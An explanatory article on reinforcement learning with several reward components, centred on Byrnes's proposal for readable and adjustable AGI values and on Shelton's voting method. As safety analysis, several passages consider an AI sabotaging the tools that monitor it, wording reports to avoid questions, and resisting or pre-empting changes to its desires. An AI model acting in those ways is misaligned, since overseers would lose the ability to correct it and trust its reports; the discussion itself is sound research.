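# Reinforcement learning from several reward signals, and what it offers for controlling the values of advanced AI

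## Rewards, values and policies: the terms needed

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act so as to collect as much reward as it can. In most systems, the reward is a single number that the agent receives after each action. Designers usually compute it by adding up several parts, such as one for finishing the task, one for saving fuel and one for not crashing, and pass only the sum to the agent. Several families of methods keep the parts separate instead, mostly so that agents learn faster, trade goals off against each other or explain their decisions. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, proposed the same separation for safety. He wanted the people in charge of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as broadly capable as a person, to be able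 to see why it values an option and to change its motives without waiting for it to relearn. Whether existing methods could make this possible depends on how agents learn what is valuable, and this section defines the terms needed to explain that.

### The loop and the return

An agent acts in a sequence of time steps. At each step, it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent's direct control, then returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy may be deterministic, or it may assign a probability to each action in each state. Training changes the policy based on the rewards.

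For example, a robot that carries supplies across a hospital might choose on each trip between a short route through a busy ward and a longer route around it. A short trip earns a reward of 4 and a long trip earns 5. In a real system, the state would include the robot's position, its battery level and who is standing in the corridor. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every trip starts from the same state and counts as one time step.

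The agent's aim is a high total over time, which researchers call the return. In the usual definition, later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If the interaction has a natural end, as in a game or a chatbot conversation, the sum stops there. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next reward. We can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to looking about 20 steps ahead.

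For the hospital robot, set γ = 0.5, which discounts later rewards more heavily than usual but gives round numbers. A robot that always goes the long way has a return of 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10, and one that always goes the short way has a return of 8.

### Values, and how an agent learns them

Returns lie in the future, so an agent has to predict them. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows a given policy from there on. The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Both values therefore depend on the policy. If the robot's policy is always to go the long way, Q(long) is 10. Q(short) is 9, which is the 4 for one short trip plus half of the 10 that follows when the robot returns to its policy. An agent with accurate Q-values can act well by taking the action with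 the highest Q-value.

How does it come by them? It could wait until an episode is over, add up what it received and average over many episodes. Temporal-difference learning (TD learning) does not wait. After every single step it corrects the old estimate with the reward that has just arrived and the current estimate for the next state, s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The quantity r + γV(s′) is the target, because a return equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. The difference between the target and the old estimate is the TD error, and the step size, α (alpha), sets how much of that error the agent corrects in each update. Suppose the robot goes the long way every time, the estimate starts at 0 and α = 0.5. After the first trip the target is 5 and the estimate rises to 2.5. After the second the target is 5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 and the estimate rises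 to 4.375. After the third the estimate is about 5.8, and it keeps rising towards the true value, 10.

Each value estimate depends on the estimate for the next step, so the effect of a changed reward spreads backwards slowly. If a designer changes the reward at the far end of a ten-step corridor, the agent's first pass corrects only the value of the last step, the second pass reaches the step before it, and so on. An agent that has learned thousands of values from an old reward needs a lot of new experience before all of them reflect a new one.

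In small problems, a lookup table can store the values, with one entry per state and action. Larger problems need a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs the values. The same update slightly adjusts the network's parameters to move its output towards the target.

### Sarsa and Q-learning

When an agent learns Q-values in this way, the target includes the Q-value of an action in the next state. Two standard algorithms differ in which action they use.

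Sarsa uses the action a′ that the agent really takes next:

target = r + γQ(s′, a′)

(The name spells out the five items in the update: state, action, reward, state, action.) Q-learning uses the action with the highest current estimate, whatever the agent then does:

target = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The two targets would agree if the agent always took the action with the highest estimate. Learning agents rarely do that, because an agent that never tries other actions may never discover a better one. A common approach is to take a random action in, say, a tenth of cases and the one with the highest estimate otherwise.

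Suppose the robot's estimates are 10 for the long way and 9 for the short way. It goes the long way, earns 5, and on the next trip experiments with the short way. Sarsa's target is 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5, while Q-learning's is 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. Over many trips, Sarsa learns the value of the policy the robot follows, including its experiments, so it is called an on-policy method. Q-learning is called off-policy because it learns the value of the best policy, which the robot doesn't quite follow.

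### Several rewards at once

The robot's reward of 4 or 5 was the sum of two reward components. The delivery component is higher for a fast trip, and the approval component falls when the robot gets in the way of staff and patients. A short trip gets 5 for delivery and −1 for approval, and a long trip gets 3 and 2. The vector reward is the list of all components at one time step, before they are added up. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) defines the multi-objective version of the learning problem by replacing the single reward with a vector reward. States, actions and discounting stay the same, and the return becomes a vector too, with one discounted total for each component.

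Many existing tasks have this structure. In Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which an agent lands a small spacecraft on a pad, the reward is the sum of nine components: a reward for landing, separate penalties for crashing, firing the main engine and firing the side engines, and five smaller terms that steer the learner towards an upright, slow and centred descent. The simulator returns only the total by default, so MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) had to modify it to get the components separately for *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

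Each component has a value of its own. The component value Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of component i alone, when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Suppose that the total reward is a weighted sum, r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ, where the weights w are numbers that the designer sets. Then for any fixed policy the total value is the same weighted sum of the component values:

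Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a)

MacGlashan and colleagues prove this line by line in their appendix, and the proof is short. Write E for the expected value when the agent starts with a in s and follows the fixed policy, Σₜ for a sum over time steps and Σᵢ for a sum over components. Then:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ,ₜ ] (put the weighted sum in place of the reward)

= E[ Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ γᵗrᵢ,ₜ ] (add up in a different order)

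= Σᵢ wᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗrᵢ,ₜ ] (the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations)

= Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s, a) (the definition of a component value)

The third step, linearity of expectation, holds even when the components are correlated, as fast deliveries and annoyed nurses tend to be. Each component can be any function of state and action, however complicated. The result does require that all components share one discount factor, that the total is a weighted sum of the components, and that every component value is computed for the same policy. The last condition is the easiest to violate without noticing.

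For the robot whose policy is always to go the long way, with both weights at 1, the numbers are these.

| | Delivery | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for one short trip | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Reward for one long trip | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Value of going the short way now, the long way afterwards | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Value of going the long way now and afterwards | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The totals 9 and 10 are the Q-values from before.

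### Which steps need a single number

Prediction does not. Temporal-difference learning works on each component separately, with the component's own reward and its own old estimate:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α [rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

With a lookup table, the weighted sum of these updates is exactly the ordinary Sarsa update for the total. For a neural network, MacGlashan and colleagues describe using m outputs instead of one and training each on its own component. This matches ordinary training only approximately, because the outputs share most of the network's parameters.

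Choosing between options requires a single number. The short way is better for delivery (8 against 6) and the long way is better for approval (4 against 1), so the two lists don't settle which is better overall. They would if one option were ahead on every component, but in general, as Vamplew and colleagues put it, vectors give no full ordering of policies. Someone therefore has to supply a rule, called a scalarization, that turns the vector into one number. The weighted sum is the simplest, but designers also use non-linear rules, for which the identity above no longer holds. The maximum in Q-learning's target also involves a choice of this kind. A designer who splits the reward must decide whether to maximise the total or each component separately, and the two decisions produce different agents.

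Byrnes says that updating the policy also requires a single number. Many agents keep their policy in a separate network instead of looking up Q-values each time they act. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. For the robot, going the short way instead of the long way changes its prospects by +2 for delivery and −3 for approval. The first change would make the short way more likely and the second would make it less likely. Its probability can only go up or down, so the weights have to combine the two changes into one number, here −1.

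### Readable and adjustable

Byrnes gave two reasons for keeping rewards separate, interpretability and control. For any method that uses several rewards, we can ask whether it helps with each.

The values are readable if an observer can see which reward components an option's value comes from. An observer who sees only the totals learns that the robot rates the long way at 10 and the short way at 9. With the component values, the observer also learns that the robot goes the long way to gain approval and gives up some delivery reward to do so. But these values are the agent's predictions and may be wrong. They also don't show how the robot expects to earn the approval. The same 4 points could come from good service or from keeping out of sight of anyone who might complain.

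The values are adjustable if changing the weights changes the agent's choices at once, without retraining. If the hospital halves the weight on approval, the short way is worth 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 8.5 and the long way 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, so a robot that compares Q-values takes the short way on its next trip. It would do so at any weight on approval below two thirds. It needs no retraining because the component values don't include the weights. A robot that acts from a separate policy network was trained under the old weights. Unless something checks the network's proposals against the new totals, the robot will keep going the long way until further training changes the network.

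Even where the choices change at once, the predictions behind them take longer to update. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their method that component values describe the policy under which the agent learned them, not the policy that would result from optimising for new weights. The robot's approval value of 1 for the short way assumed a single short trip followed by a return to the long way. After the weights change, the robot goes the short way every time, and the true component values are 10 for delivery and −2 for approval. Someone who had read the old table before turning the weight down would have expected approval to stay slightly positive.

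## Byrnes's proposal: one value for each part of the reward

Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AGI safety, focusing on brain algorithms, published his proposal in January 2021 as a forum post titled *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*. He labelled it brainstorming, asked readers to correct his mistakes and reported no experiment. The post starts from two defects he saw in the reward systems of both brains and existing AI.

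### What a single value leaves out

The first defect is that a single value doesn't show why the system values something. Suppose an AGI is considering a change to the way it thinks, and its overseers want to know whether it is improving its reasoning in a way they would endorse or preparing to sabotage the tools they use to monitor it. The thought would have a high value in either case, so the value wouldn't help them tell which it was. They could still examine other things, such as the concepts the thought is connected to and the occasions on which it came up before. A single value also makes it hard to distinguish what the system wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else, because learning assigns a high value to both.

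The second defect is that a change in someone's desires takes time to change their behavior. Byrnes asked readers to imagine that an alien deletes a person's desire to be respected by the people they admire. The person's next joke still gets a laugh but brings them no pleasure, and after a few more like it they stop joking. Other habits take longer to fade. Someone may have watched football for years because it helped them fit in with their friends, perhaps without noticing the connection. They would first lose interest in fitting in, then in thinking of themselves as a football fan, and finally in football.

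An AGI would go through the same slow process after its designers corrected its reward. Byrnes doubted that anyone could train an early AGI in less than a year, so he ruled out retraining from scratch. He didn't want to wait for dangerous motives to fade either. He compared the problem to steering a car, where the wheels have to respond as soon as the driver turns the steering wheel.

### The design

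Byrnes assumed that developers would build an AGI's reward from many components, each meaning something different to them. Early in training, one component might reward the system for predicting speech sounds. Later, a separate component might reward it for following each command, so overseers could tell whether the system rates an option highly because of yesterday's command or last week's.

In Byrnes's design, the agent receives these components separately and learns a component value for each. If it uses a neural network, the network has one output per component. The agent adds up the component values to compare options. Policy learning is unchanged and uses the sum of the components' TD errors.

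Byrnes pointed out that, up to this point, the agent should behave just like an ordinary one (only approximately for a neural network, as explained in the previous section). But people can now inspect the parts and change how the agent combines them. They can drop a component, change its weight or replace the sum with another function. Byrnes suggested that the minimum might be useful, because an agent using it would act only if every component favoured the action.

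For example, suppose an AI research assistant is choosing between three plans for the day. In P1, it prepares an impressive demonstration for its supervisors. In P2, it runs the slow experiments the project needs. In P3, it splits its time between the two and also tidies the shared database, as a supervisor told it to yesterday.

| Plan | Task | Praise | Yesterday's command | Sum | Sum without praise | Minimum |
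|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| P2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| P3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

An assistant that uses the sum chooses P1. Supervisors who look at the components can see that two thirds of P1's value comes from expected praise. If they think this is a bad reason to choose P1, they can drop praise from the sum, and the assistant will choose P2 at the next comparison. Reducing the weight on praise can also be enough. With a weight w on praise, P1 is worth 3 + 6w and P2 is worth 7 + w, so P2 is worth more at any weight below 0.8.

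An assistant that uses the minimum chooses P3, the only plan that does reasonably well on all three components. But under this rule, lowering a component's weight can make it matter more. If the supervisors cut the weight on praise to a tenth, the praise entries become 0.6, 0.1 and 0.25. These are the smallest numbers in their rows, so the assistant chooses by praise alone and picks P1. Supervisors who want praise to matter less have to remove it or scale it up. Byrnes also didn't discuss how to train the policy when the assistant uses the minimum. If the policy still learns from the summed errors, it will get better at proposing plans with a high sum, and the assistant will keep rejecting them.

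The component values alone probably would not have exposed the sabotage in Byrnes's first example. Like the hospital robot's approval value, a high praise value doesn't show how the system expects to earn the praise. It could do so by reasoning better or by disabling the tools that reveal its mistakes. Byrnes said he did not expect a complete solution to interpretability and hoped only to make the reward system "less than totally useless" for it.

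### Leaving the policy alone

The new weights affect the value comparisons immediately, while the policy adapts only with further training. Byrnes thought this was probably safe enough, because the new values would rule out any bad plans the old policy still produced. In his example, the person who no longer cares about respect would still think of making jokes or watching football, but would find the idea unappealing and drop it as soon as they considered it. He argued that an AGI is only really dangerous when it comes up with clever ideas that its programmers didn't think of, and that this kind of planning would almost certainly use the value function, at least in a system built like a brain.

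The argument depends on the agent evaluating an action before taking it. Byrnes granted that a person might sometimes tell the joke out of habit, without thinking, and animal experiments support this. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and researchers then make the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat until it is full. A rat that presses to get the food soon presses less, but once pressing has become a habit, the rat tends to keep doing it.

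Byrnes would reply that habits are old behaviour and that the danger lies in new ideas. But old behaviour can be harmful too. Suppose an agent has learned over thousands of tasks to word its reports so that nobody asks questions. If it does so by habit, without comparing alternatives, lowering the weight on praise won't stop it. The habit may even be why the designers wanted to change the weights.

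The old policy also limits the options that the new values can choose from. Byrnes explained that agents need a policy because there are far too many possible plans to evaluate them all. Suppose the research assistant's policy, trained while praise still counted, proposes only P1 and P3. With praise removed, the assistant picks P3, worth 5, and never considers P2, worth 7. Changing the weights has improved its behaviour, but it will find the best plan only after its policy has learned to propose it.

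The argument fails completely for many existing agents because they choose actions using only the policy, as a hospital robot with a separate policy network would. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training method, uses a value function during training to measure whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. After training, the agent draws its actions from the policy network alone. Even an agent with a learned model of its environment may work this way, since developers can use PPO to train a policy inside the model.

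A language model that writes out a plan likewise draws each word from its policy, and in standard use no value function checks the result. Byrnes explains in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that he normally has in mind systems whose behaviour comes entirely or almost entirely from reinforcement learning, whereas he describes today's language models as getting most of their tendencies from pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. Developers could still add a check to an agent that acts from its policy by having it propose several actions and scoring each with component values. The method would then protect people only to the extent that this check ran before every action that mattered.

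### The expected cost

Byrnes estimated that separate values would add a few percent to the computing resources a system needs. In most neural networks, the connections from the last hidden layer to the outputs are a very small fraction of the total, so going from one value output to 20 adds little. In a network with a million parameters and 512 units in its last hidden layer, 19 extra outputs add 19 × 513 = 9,747 parameters, or about 1%. Byrnes thought that the predictions might even become more accurate, because the separate components provide a lot of information about how the reward works. He also compared this with the brain, where he believed that the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures, store and compute values. The relevant part has perhaps a hundredth of the volume of the neocortex, which does most of the other learning. These were informed guesses, and others only later measured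 the extra resources needed in working agents.

Byrnes rejected the more thorough option of learning a separate policy for each component. He thought it would take several times as much computation, and he saw no obvious way to blend the resulting policies. He also argued that deep reinforcement learning needs on-policy learning, which is impossible for several rewards at once. This argument is too strong, since off-policy methods such as Q-learning can learn about several rewards from the same experience.

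### The literature he had missed

Byrnes had made what he called an extremely cursory search for earlier work. He found some papers on learning from several reward signals but considered them only superficially related to his idea and not directly applicable to AGI safety. He wrote that perhaps the proposal was useful mainly for safety, or it was stupid, or he hadn't found the right part of the literature.

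John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI and the inventor of PPO, answered with a reading list. He said there was a decent amount of work on multiple rewards, though researchers often describe it as learning about multiple goals. The oldest system on his list was Horde, from 2011, which he called a classic. In Horde, many small learners run side by side on one robot's stream of experience. Each learns to predict a different quantity and can use the off-policy learning that Byrnes had left out.

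Schulman also mentioned OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Its network had extra outputs, called prediction heads, that forecast things like whether its team would win. Schulman said the developers used them mostly for interpretability and diagnostics. They are close to the first half of Byrnes's idea, since people could read the system's predictions while it played. But a forecast of winning is not a component of the reward, and giving the forecasts different weights would not have changed how the system played.

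A second commenter thought that most of the listed papers were less relevant because they are about training policies for many different goals. The commenter made an exception for successor features, describing them as exactly the case of a multidimensional value function without multidimensional policy learning. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) considers tasks in which the reward changes but the environment does not. The agent predicts the future totals of certain features of its experience and keeps these predictions separate from the weights that turn features into reward. If the features are the reward components themselves, the predictions are component values. The commenter said that the paper addressed Byrnes's second motive, the delay after a change of reward, and that a follow-up might well have addressed the first.

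Byrnes thanked the commenters, and in August 2021 he added a note to the top of the post saying he now believed the idea was viable even at the cost and performance people would demand of an AGI, partly because machine learning already had similar methods. The commenters had shown that his design was less new than he thought, but none of them cited a test of it for his purpose, which was to correct the motives of a system that might be dangerous.

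### Planners that already adapt

Another commenter challenged the second motive, arguing that slow adaptation is a feature of model-free learning, in which the agent stores values and corrects them from experience. A model-based agent uses a model of how its environment responds to its actions to work out where each plan would lead. If social approval stops being rewarding, such an agent foresees that plans leading to approval will no longer be rewarded, and it switches at once. Psychologists use this difference to study animals. When the reward at the end of a maze changes, a mouse that plans ahead can change its route immediately, while one that relies on stored values has to reach the end several times first.

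Byrnes replied that he didn't quite agree, because "model-based" and "model-free" are broad terms that cover many different things. He then called the question moot, since he had come to believe that the brain uses an algorithm similar in spirit to his proposal. He was right that the labels are crude. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* argues that the simple division into model-free and model-based learning cannot explain how people behave in a standard psychology experiment. In the experiment, people make two choices in a row, and researchers try to infer whether they are planning or repeating whatever was rewarded.

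The question still matters for designers, and the answer depends on how the planner is built. The objection is correct if the planner can look ahead to the very end of each plan and computes rewards from a formula that people can edit. But most planners can look only a limited number of steps ahead and use a learned value to stand for everything after that. Suppose that a planner looks 15 steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99 and that every step brings the same reward. Those 15 steps account for only 14% of the return, and the other 86% comes from the learned value. If the designers remove praise from the formula, the planner stops counting praise in those 15 steps, but the learned value still includes it. With component values, the designers could remove praise from the learned value as well.

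The agent may have learned the reward formula itself. In the discussion of *Reward is not enough*, Byrnes describes an agent that learns to predict its reward and judges plans by that prediction, while a separate process keeps correcting the predictor to match the actual rewards. When the designers change the reward, this agent plans with the old one until the predictor has been corrected. If the predictor has a separate output for each component of the reward, the designers can drop a component immediately. So planning ahead reduces the delay that worried Byrnes, and separate components can remove much of the remaining delay.

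### Evidence from the brain

In a note of August 2021, Byrnes gave a second reason for confidence. He thought that the brain "does more-or-less exactly" what he had proposed. If so, a learner can keep its values separate and still be very capable.

Some animal behaviour fits this proposal well. In one experiment that Byrnes discusses in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, rats learned that a spray of very salty water followed the appearance of a small stick. The researchers then gave them an injection that made them short of salt. Almost instantly, the rats ran to the stick and gnawed at it, although no salt water came. A single stored value would have kept them away, because all their experience with the stick had been bad. If a rat instead predicts salt separately, it can revalue the stick as soon as its need for salt changes.

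The other experiment is evidence against separate values. Rats had learned to press a lever for sugar water, which is especially satisfying to a thirsty animal. Thirst made them press more only after they had drunk the sugar water while thirsty. If they had been learning a separate value for water all along, thirst should have raised its weight and changed their behaviour without any new experience.

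Brain recordings give some further support. Dopamine neurons signal whether a reward was better or worse than expected, much like the TD error, and many models treat their output as one number sent to the rest of the brain. In 2024 Beren Millidge and colleagues proposed a model in which the brain learns separate values for different kinds of reward, such as food and water, and weights them by the body's current needs. The model predicts that individual dopamine neurons respond more to some kinds of reward than to others. In recordings from a monkey, the researchers found that some neurons responded more to signs of food and others more to signs of drink, though the neurons also reflected how much the animal valued the reward overall.

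Those recordings came from a single animal, and the researchers called their test preliminary. A brain also seems more likely to track food and water separately, since the body runs short of them at different times, than to have a separate value for the respect of admired people, which was Byrnes's example. The evidence makes the general design plausible but is too weak to support "more-or-less exactly".

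### From weights to the choice of rewards

Byrnes kept using the idea in his work on brain-like AGI. In his 2022 series on the subject, he calls the predictors "thought assessors". Each one learns to predict a particular signal that the innate parts of the brain would send if the current thought were carried through. He has described them as roughly a multidimensional value function and a simple approach to interpretability. In the revised series, introduced in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, he describes the brain as running a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented for machines, with innate drives such as pain and hunger as its reward function. He still calls the safe use of such an algorithm an open technical problem.

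In 2023, Byrnes considered a more direct way to change what an AGI wants, in which people would search its model of the world for particular concepts and set their values by hand. The 2021 design could adjust only components the designers had defined before training, whereas this plan could use any concept the AGI had learned. Byrnes lists several problems with such plans. Designers would have to decide which concepts to value and how much. A concept that is clear in familiar cases may become unclear when the AGI learns more or thinks of a plan unlike anything people have tried. Designers would also need to keep the AGI safe until it had learned the concepts they wanted it to care about, and they might find its own intentions especially hard to identify.

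In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes discusses how far training should go in reshaping a system's desires. One difficulty is that the AGI may try to keep its current desires, either by avoiding experiences that would change them or by hacking into itself to block the change. The steering-wheel comparison left this out, since a car doesn't try to stop its driver from turning the wheel. An AGI that could see its praise component and expected people to remove that component might act first to prevent them. The ability to change the weights immediately would then be useful only if the AGI couldn't access them.

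The same post considers rewards that depend on what the AGI is thinking as well as on what it does, with human social instincts as the model. Byrnes now works on the broader question of how to design reward functions. In 2021 he took the reward components as given and asked how to keep them separate. But the assistant in the three-plan example has no component for honesty, for instance, and changing the weights on task, praise and yesterday's command cannot add one.

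Byrnes doubts that designers could write down everything they need. In a discussion of *We don't tend to imagine humans directly building superintelligence*, he agrees that it is hopeless to look for a reward function that judges an AI's behaviour as good or bad and stays reliable all the way to superintelligence. He also expects a future AGI to keep learning from new rewards while it is in use. Its component values would therefore keep changing, and overseers would have to read them repeatedly.

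## Shelton's voting method for several sources of reward

Researchers were building agents with several goals long before Byrnes wrote his post. When the goals conflicted, the agents usually either added up the goals' values or acted on only one goal. In *The Efficient Learning of Multiple Task Sequences* (1992), Singh trained a simulated robot on tasks such as visiting place A, then B, then C. The robot had a separate network of Q-values for each place, and a switch picked one network at each time step, so the goals never competed. Jonas Karlsson, whose 1997 doctoral thesis was on multiple goals, trained a separate module for each goal at the same time and combined the modules' values to estimate an action's overall value.

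Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, compared several ways of choosing between competing goals. His simulated house robot had to pick up dirt, put out fires, watch strangers, stay out of the family's way and return to its plug. In most versions, each goal had its own learner, with its own reward and Q-values, and each learner proposed an action. The simplest rule was to obey the learner with the highest Q-value. Under another rule, W-learning, the robot obeyed the learner that stood to lose most if it didn't get its way. Humphrys gives an example with two learners:

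| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to learner A | 1.1 | 1 |
| Value to learner B | 0 | 0.9 |

The highest value is 1.1, so under the simplest rule the robot takes action 1 and B gets nothing. Under W-learning it takes action 2, because A loses only 0.1 from action 2, while B would lose 0.9 from action 1. Adding up the values also favours action 2, by 1.9 to 1.1. Humphrys described summing without testing it, and later methods used it.

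A robot with one ordinary Q-learner scored 6.3 points per 100 steps. A hand-written program scored 8.6, the highest-value rule 15.3 and the best version of W-learning 18.2. The comparison somewhat favours the separate learners, because Humphrys ran an automated search for their best reward sizes. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) found in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* that an agent with one learner per need learned from less experience than one with a single network.

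Humphrys had to search for good reward sizes because larger rewards gave a learner more control. If we multiply A's rewards by ten, A stands to lose 1 instead of 0.1, so it beats B and gets action 1, although its goal is otherwise unchanged. A designer who sets every reward can use this to make some goals stronger, but it becomes a problem when the rewards come from different people.

### Two reasons to keep the sources apart

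Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that avoids this problem. He had two reasons for recording which source each reward came from. One was that the weights on the sources may change. An investor who weighs profit against risk may later want to take fewer risks, and an agent that has learned only from the total reward would have to relearn from scratch. Byrnes also worried about the delay from relearning, but for safety reasons.

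The other reason was that rewards from different people have no common scale. Shelton imagined a home entertainment system that chooses television programmes, with a dial for each resident to reward it. If one resident gives rewards twice as large as another's, a system that adds them will give that resident more control. The designer can't correct for this from the numbers alone, because larger rewards might reflect stronger feelings or just a different way of using the dial. Shelton also expected people who knew they were training the system to choose their rewards strategically.

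Other researchers have since faced the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) trains agents to act on several ethical theories at once. It proposes giving each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the scale of its rewards. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) combines people's rankings of policies, and these rankings have no scale.

### Votes and stored preferences

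Shelton's method limits how much control each source can have. The agent sees an observation x, such as who is in the room, and chooses each action a with a probability π(x, a). Every source present has one unit of effort to divide among all the observations. For each observation, it also has a vote, which is a set of probabilities for the actions. The policy is the average of the votes, weighted by effort:

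π(x, a) = Σₛ eₛ(x)vₛ(x, a) / Σₛ eₛ(x)

Here eₛ(x) is the effort that source s spends on observation x, and vₛ(x, a) is its vote for action a. If one resident spends 0.6 on evenings and another spends 0.2, the first resident's vote counts three times as much in the evening, but that resident has less effort left for other times.

Shelton uses a one-state example to show why learning the votes directly would mislead the agent. We can picture the example as a television with two channels and two viewers. Ana wants only channel 1, and Ben wants an equal mix. Ana votes (1, 0), so Ben has to vote (0, 1) to get the equal mix he wants, a policy of (0.5, 0.5). If Ana then leaves, only Ben's vote remains and the television shows only channel 2, which Ben never wanted, since he voted that way only to offset Ana's vote.

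The agent therefore stores each source's preferences and works out the votes from them. It estimates a source's average reward per time step from how far the policy is from the one that source would like best:

estimated return = bₛ − cₛ Σₓ βₛ(x) D(pₛ(x), π(x))

Here pₛ is the source's preferred probabilities, and βₛ(x) is how much observation x matters to the source. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₐ pₛ(x, a) log[pₛ(x, a)/π(x, a)], which is zero when the policy matches the preference and grows as the two differ more. The agent fits pₛ and βₛ to the average rewards it received under the policies it has tried.

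The constants bₛ and cₛ absorb the scale of the rewards. If Ben doubles all his rewards, both constants double, while his preferred mix and the importance of each observation stay the same. Only the mix and the importance affect his votes, so he gains no control. Shelton also wanted protection against other transformations that preserve the order of the returns, such as squaring positive ones. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because a curved transformation can change which preferences fit the data best.

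The agent finds the votes by treating the sources as players in a game and looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. It starts with votes equal to the stored preferences. It then calculates each source's best response to the others' votes, replaces all the votes at once, and repeats until they stop changing. This gives the votes in the example when Ana and Ben are both present. If Ana is gone, Ben's best vote is his true preference, (0.5, 0.5).

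### The two experiments

Shelton tested the method in two small simulated worlds. In one, the load-unload problem, an agent at a junction chooses between a loading point and three delivery points. Each delivery point has its own source, which gives a reward of 1 when cargo arrives there. The agent can't observe whether it is carrying cargo or remember where it has just been, so it has to choose at random.

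After 300 rounds of 200 steps, the agent had learned each source's preference, which was for it to choose equally between loading and that source's delivery point. The votes heavily favoured delivery, and the resulting policy chose all four destinations about equally often. Shelton then removed the left-hand source. The agent used its stored preferences to calculate a new equilibrium and changed its policy without further learning. With exact preferences, the equations give loading and the two remaining delivery points a probability of one third each.

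The equilibrium with three sources is fair, but all three could receive more reward. To make a delivery, the agent must visit the loading point and then go directly to the delivery point. If it chooses each destination a quarter of the time, it delivers to a given point on 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of its trips. If it loaded half the time and divided the other trips equally, the figure would be 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12, a third more for every source. The sources don't reach this outcome because each one benefits from the others' votes for loading and puts most of its own vote on delivery.

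The one-way door problem has 15 states arranged in two loops that share a central state. One source rewards the agent for passing through a door on the left loop, and the other rewards it for passing through a door on the right loop. The agent moves left or right, and a tenth of its moves go the wrong way. After 1,000 rounds of 100 steps, most of both sources' effort went to the central state, where their disagreement mattered most. There the agent picked a loop at random and then went quickly round it. When Shelton removed one source, the agent switched to the ideal policy for the other.

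Averaging the two ideal policies would have worked badly, because the sources disagree in all the states near the centre and the agent would have moved back and forth there at random. Summing the rewards fails too. Going round one loop forever earns the highest possible total, and so does dividing time between the two, so the agent has no incentive to visit both. Byrnes's default rule of adding up component values has the same problem.

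### How far the method goes

In these small worlds, people could adjust the agent by removing a source of reward. Shelton's first reason for separating the rewards was to let people change their weights, but he didn't test this. A designer could presumably change the weights by allowing some sources more effort. Adding a source would require learning, because the agent would have to discover that source's preferences.

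An observer can also read the stored preferences to see which action each source favours in each state and how much that state matters for that source. Component values describe only the policy under which the agent learned them, whereas Shelton's formula estimates a source's return for any policy, including the one the agent will follow after a source leaves.

The accuracy of those estimates depends on the formula, which assumes that each source has one best policy. Shelton explains that this assumption fails in the load-unload problem if the agent gets one bit of memory. The agent could use 1 to mean "carrying cargo" and 0 to mean "empty", or the other way round. Either convention works well, but a mixture of them doesn't, and the formula can't represent two separate best policies. His experiments therefore used only policies that choose actions from the current observation alone. The method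 also stores a number for every combination of source, observation and action, which would be impossible for an agent that sees camera images.

Shelton soon worked on a better estimator. *Policy Improvement for POMDPs Using Normalized Importance Sampling* (Shelton, 2001) estimates a new policy's return by giving more weight to past experiences that the policy would have been more likely to produce. The method doesn't assume a single peak, and Shelton extended it to policies with memory. His thesis, *Importance Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Objectives* (Shelton, 2001), used the approach to balance several objectives in an automated market-maker, a program that offers to buy and sell in a financial market.

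### Can people gain by lying?

Shelton claimed that his algorithm ensures that no source could do better by "lying" about its true reward function. He argued that the agent already chooses the best votes for each source. The claim holds in the one-state example, because Ben's vote can cancel Ana's and restore the equal mix whatever preferences she pretends to have.

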